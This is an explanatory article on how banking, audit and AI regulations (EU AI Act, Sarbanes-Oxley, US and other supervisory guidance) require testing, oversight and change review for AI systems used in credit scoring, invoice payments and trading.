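A bank that uses a credit-scoring system is a *deployer*, even if it bought the system from someone else. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the system for the first time, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. If a credit agent wrongly rejects young applicants with short credit histories, the provider's accuracy tests may not reveal the problem, because the effect depends on which customers the bank serves and what happens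 after a rejection.

### Company accounts and the people who sign them

The invoice company faces binding requirements if its shares trade on a US exchange. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. At larger listed companies, the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls. The law does not require a company to test an AI process before launch, but launching an untested one can leave management without the evidence it needs for its annual assessment.

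The central question is whether the company has a material weakness, which is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies in its controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it could influence a reasonable investor. Management cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness.

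A company can have a material weakness before any misstatement occurs. If the invoice company's auditor considers a $2 million error material, the month-long fault in the exposure example would exceed that threshold, with 3,000 wrong payments worth $2.4 million. If such a fault is reasonably possible and no control would find it before the company published its accounts, the company may have a material weakness even in a year without any wrong payments.

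The error in the accounts can be smaller than the value of the wrong payments. If each of the 3,000 payments were 10 percent too high, expenses would be overstated by about $240,000 at most. If the money went to the wrong suppliers instead, total expenses could be correct, but the accounts would show $2.4 million of unpaid bills as paid. Management therefore has to work out how payment errors affect the accounts before deciding whether they are material.

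The chief executive and finance chief must also certify the company's annual and quarterly reports. They take responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies. Under a separate provision, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. Executives can take a vendor's assurance into account, but they remain responsible for what they certify.

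Management must base its assessment on a recognised control framework, and most US companies use COSO's. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI applies that framework to language models, but it isn't a new legal requirement. The company still has to show how each control prevents or detects a specific error in the accounts.

An auditor needs to know what the control is. If the exceptions agent proposes an amount and a clerk approves it, the clerk's review is the control, and the auditor needs evidence of what the clerk compared and what happened when something didn't match. Staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned in 2013 that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The results of a seeded-error test are better evidence because the errors are known in advance.

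If software makes the decision without a clerk, the auditor needs evidence about the software's operation, access rights and changes. The auditor may be able to rely on benchmarking for the fixed price rule, but needs more frequent evidence for the language model. The auditor must also evaluate whether information the company produces is accurate and complete. For instance, if the agent prepares the payment report that the controller reviews every month, the controller can review it carefully and still miss payments that the agent left out.

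An auditor's test may also have a different purpose from the company's launch test. Audit firms often examine about 25 instances of a manual control that operates many times a day. If all 25 are satisfactory, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the control fails less than about 11 percent of the time. Auditors can combine that result with other evidence about the accounts, but the invoice company can't use it to prove that at most 0.5 percent of its payments are wrong.

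Changes late in the year leave little time to test new controls, because management assesses controls as of the last day of the financial year. Under AS 2201, a new control must have operated long enough for the auditor to test it. If the company replaces its model on 15 December, a daily control has about 12 working days of evidence by 31 December, and a monthly review may have operated only once. The company can avoid this by scheduling major changes earlier in the year or keeping the old control until January. US independence rules prevent an audit firm from building controls it then audits, so the auditor can't design the replacement.

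### What counts as a material change?

When a supplier replaces the model in an AI process, the legal consequences depend on what the process does and which rules apply.

The AI Act has the most precise definition. It calls a change after launch a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. If a credit model continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

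A lender could therefore plan monthly updates with new repayment data and specify how far the model may change. Adding applicants' location data would fall outside that plan and could affect compliance with the data requirements. Changing a system's purpose can also change who is responsible for it. If a bank starts using a budgeting tool that isn't high-risk to score loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If a system is already in use when the new duties begin, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly.

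The trading rules do not define "substantial update" or "material change". Before a firm makes a material change to its live trading systems, someone designated by senior management must review it, and the depth of the review depends on the size of the change. The firm must also record what changed and when, who changed it and who approved it. An examiner can then check whether the firm approved the change, but may still disagree with the firm about whether it was material.

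Under the April 2026 bank guidance, how often a bank validates a model depends partly on the frequency and scope of changes, and using the model for a new purpose calls for additional analysis. The guidance doesn't list changes that require a new validation. Under the OCC's November framework, a bank may document the purpose again and reassess the risks after a material change. Steptoe says changes such as new authority or access to customer data can materially alter an agent's risk.

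Each quarter, management must evaluate whether the company's internal control over financial reporting has changed, and the company must disclose any change that has materially affected that control or is reasonably likely to. Replacing the invoice reader might not require disclosure if an unchanged price check and an effective clerk review still catch its errors. Removing the clerk's approval could require it even if the model stays the same.

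A company should therefore record the legal test for each process in its invalidation list. A change may still need a regression test even if it isn't a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, and a change that voids the company's own assessment doesn't necessarily require public disclosure.

### Binding tests or the firm's own judgement?

| Rules | Who is covered | Binding? | Before launch | After a change |
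|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion; excludes generative and agentic AI | No | Validation, or earlier use under controls | Validation according to the scope and frequency of changes |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and foreign banks' federal branches and agencies | No | May document purpose, assess risk and test | May update documents, risk assessment and tests |
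| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | No, but MAS considers how well they are followed | Testing in proportion to risk | Change management and monitoring |
| Canada's E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions, from May 2027 | Supervisory guidance | Independent review | Review of significant modifications |
| UK's SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal capital models | Supervisory expectations | Independent validation | Revalidation according to the change |
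| EU trading regulation | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | Testing, authorisation and preset limits | Review of material changes; new tests for substantial updates |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of credit scoring for individuals, from December 2027 | Yes | Conformity and rights assessments | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | Yes | No separate launch test | Quarterly evaluation and disclosure of material changes |

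The main disagreement is over how much a regulator should prescribe and how much to leave to the firm. The US agencies argue that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another that has different risks or uses the same model differently. A detailed rule can also become outdated. If a regulator had required every AI system to give identical answers when run twice on the same input, banks would have had trouble using language models even for drafts that an employee rewrites.

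Flexibility has a weakness, since the bank that saves money by launching an agent also chooses how to test it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises SR 26-2 for leaving out agents just as banks connect them into networks. The 2011 guidance called for each model to have a named owner, an independent validator and monitoring. When one agent's output becomes another's input, it is harder to say who is responsible for the final decision. The article cites a Deloitte report in which almost three-quarters of companies planned to use autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had mature governance for them. Those figures aren't specific to banks, but they suggest that relying on firms' existing governance is optimistic.

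The OCC's framework partly addresses this criticism by giving examiners questions to ask about ownership, permissions and oversight, but it sets no enforceable standard for the answers. An examiner who finds a payment agent with no tested stop function must show that existing law or the rules on safe banking require one, whereas under the EU trading regulation a missing kill function is itself a violation.

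Binding rules can't guarantee that a firm follows them or that its controls work. Knight Capital was subject to a US rule on market access when its order router failed in 2012. The rule gave the SEC grounds to punish Knight afterwards, but we can't tell from one case how many similar failures it prevented at other firms.

The case for binding requirements is strongest for checks that every firm can carry out without agreeing on an acceptable error rate. A regulator could require a tested way to stop payments, a limit on the first release, a record of every action and a review by someone independent of the launch team. An error limit is harder to write into law because the harm depends on what the AI does. For example, an AI that handles 2,000 items a day with an error rate of 0.5 percent makes ten errors a day. An employee can correct them if the AI only drafts the items, but if it makes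 payments, the company may never recover the money.
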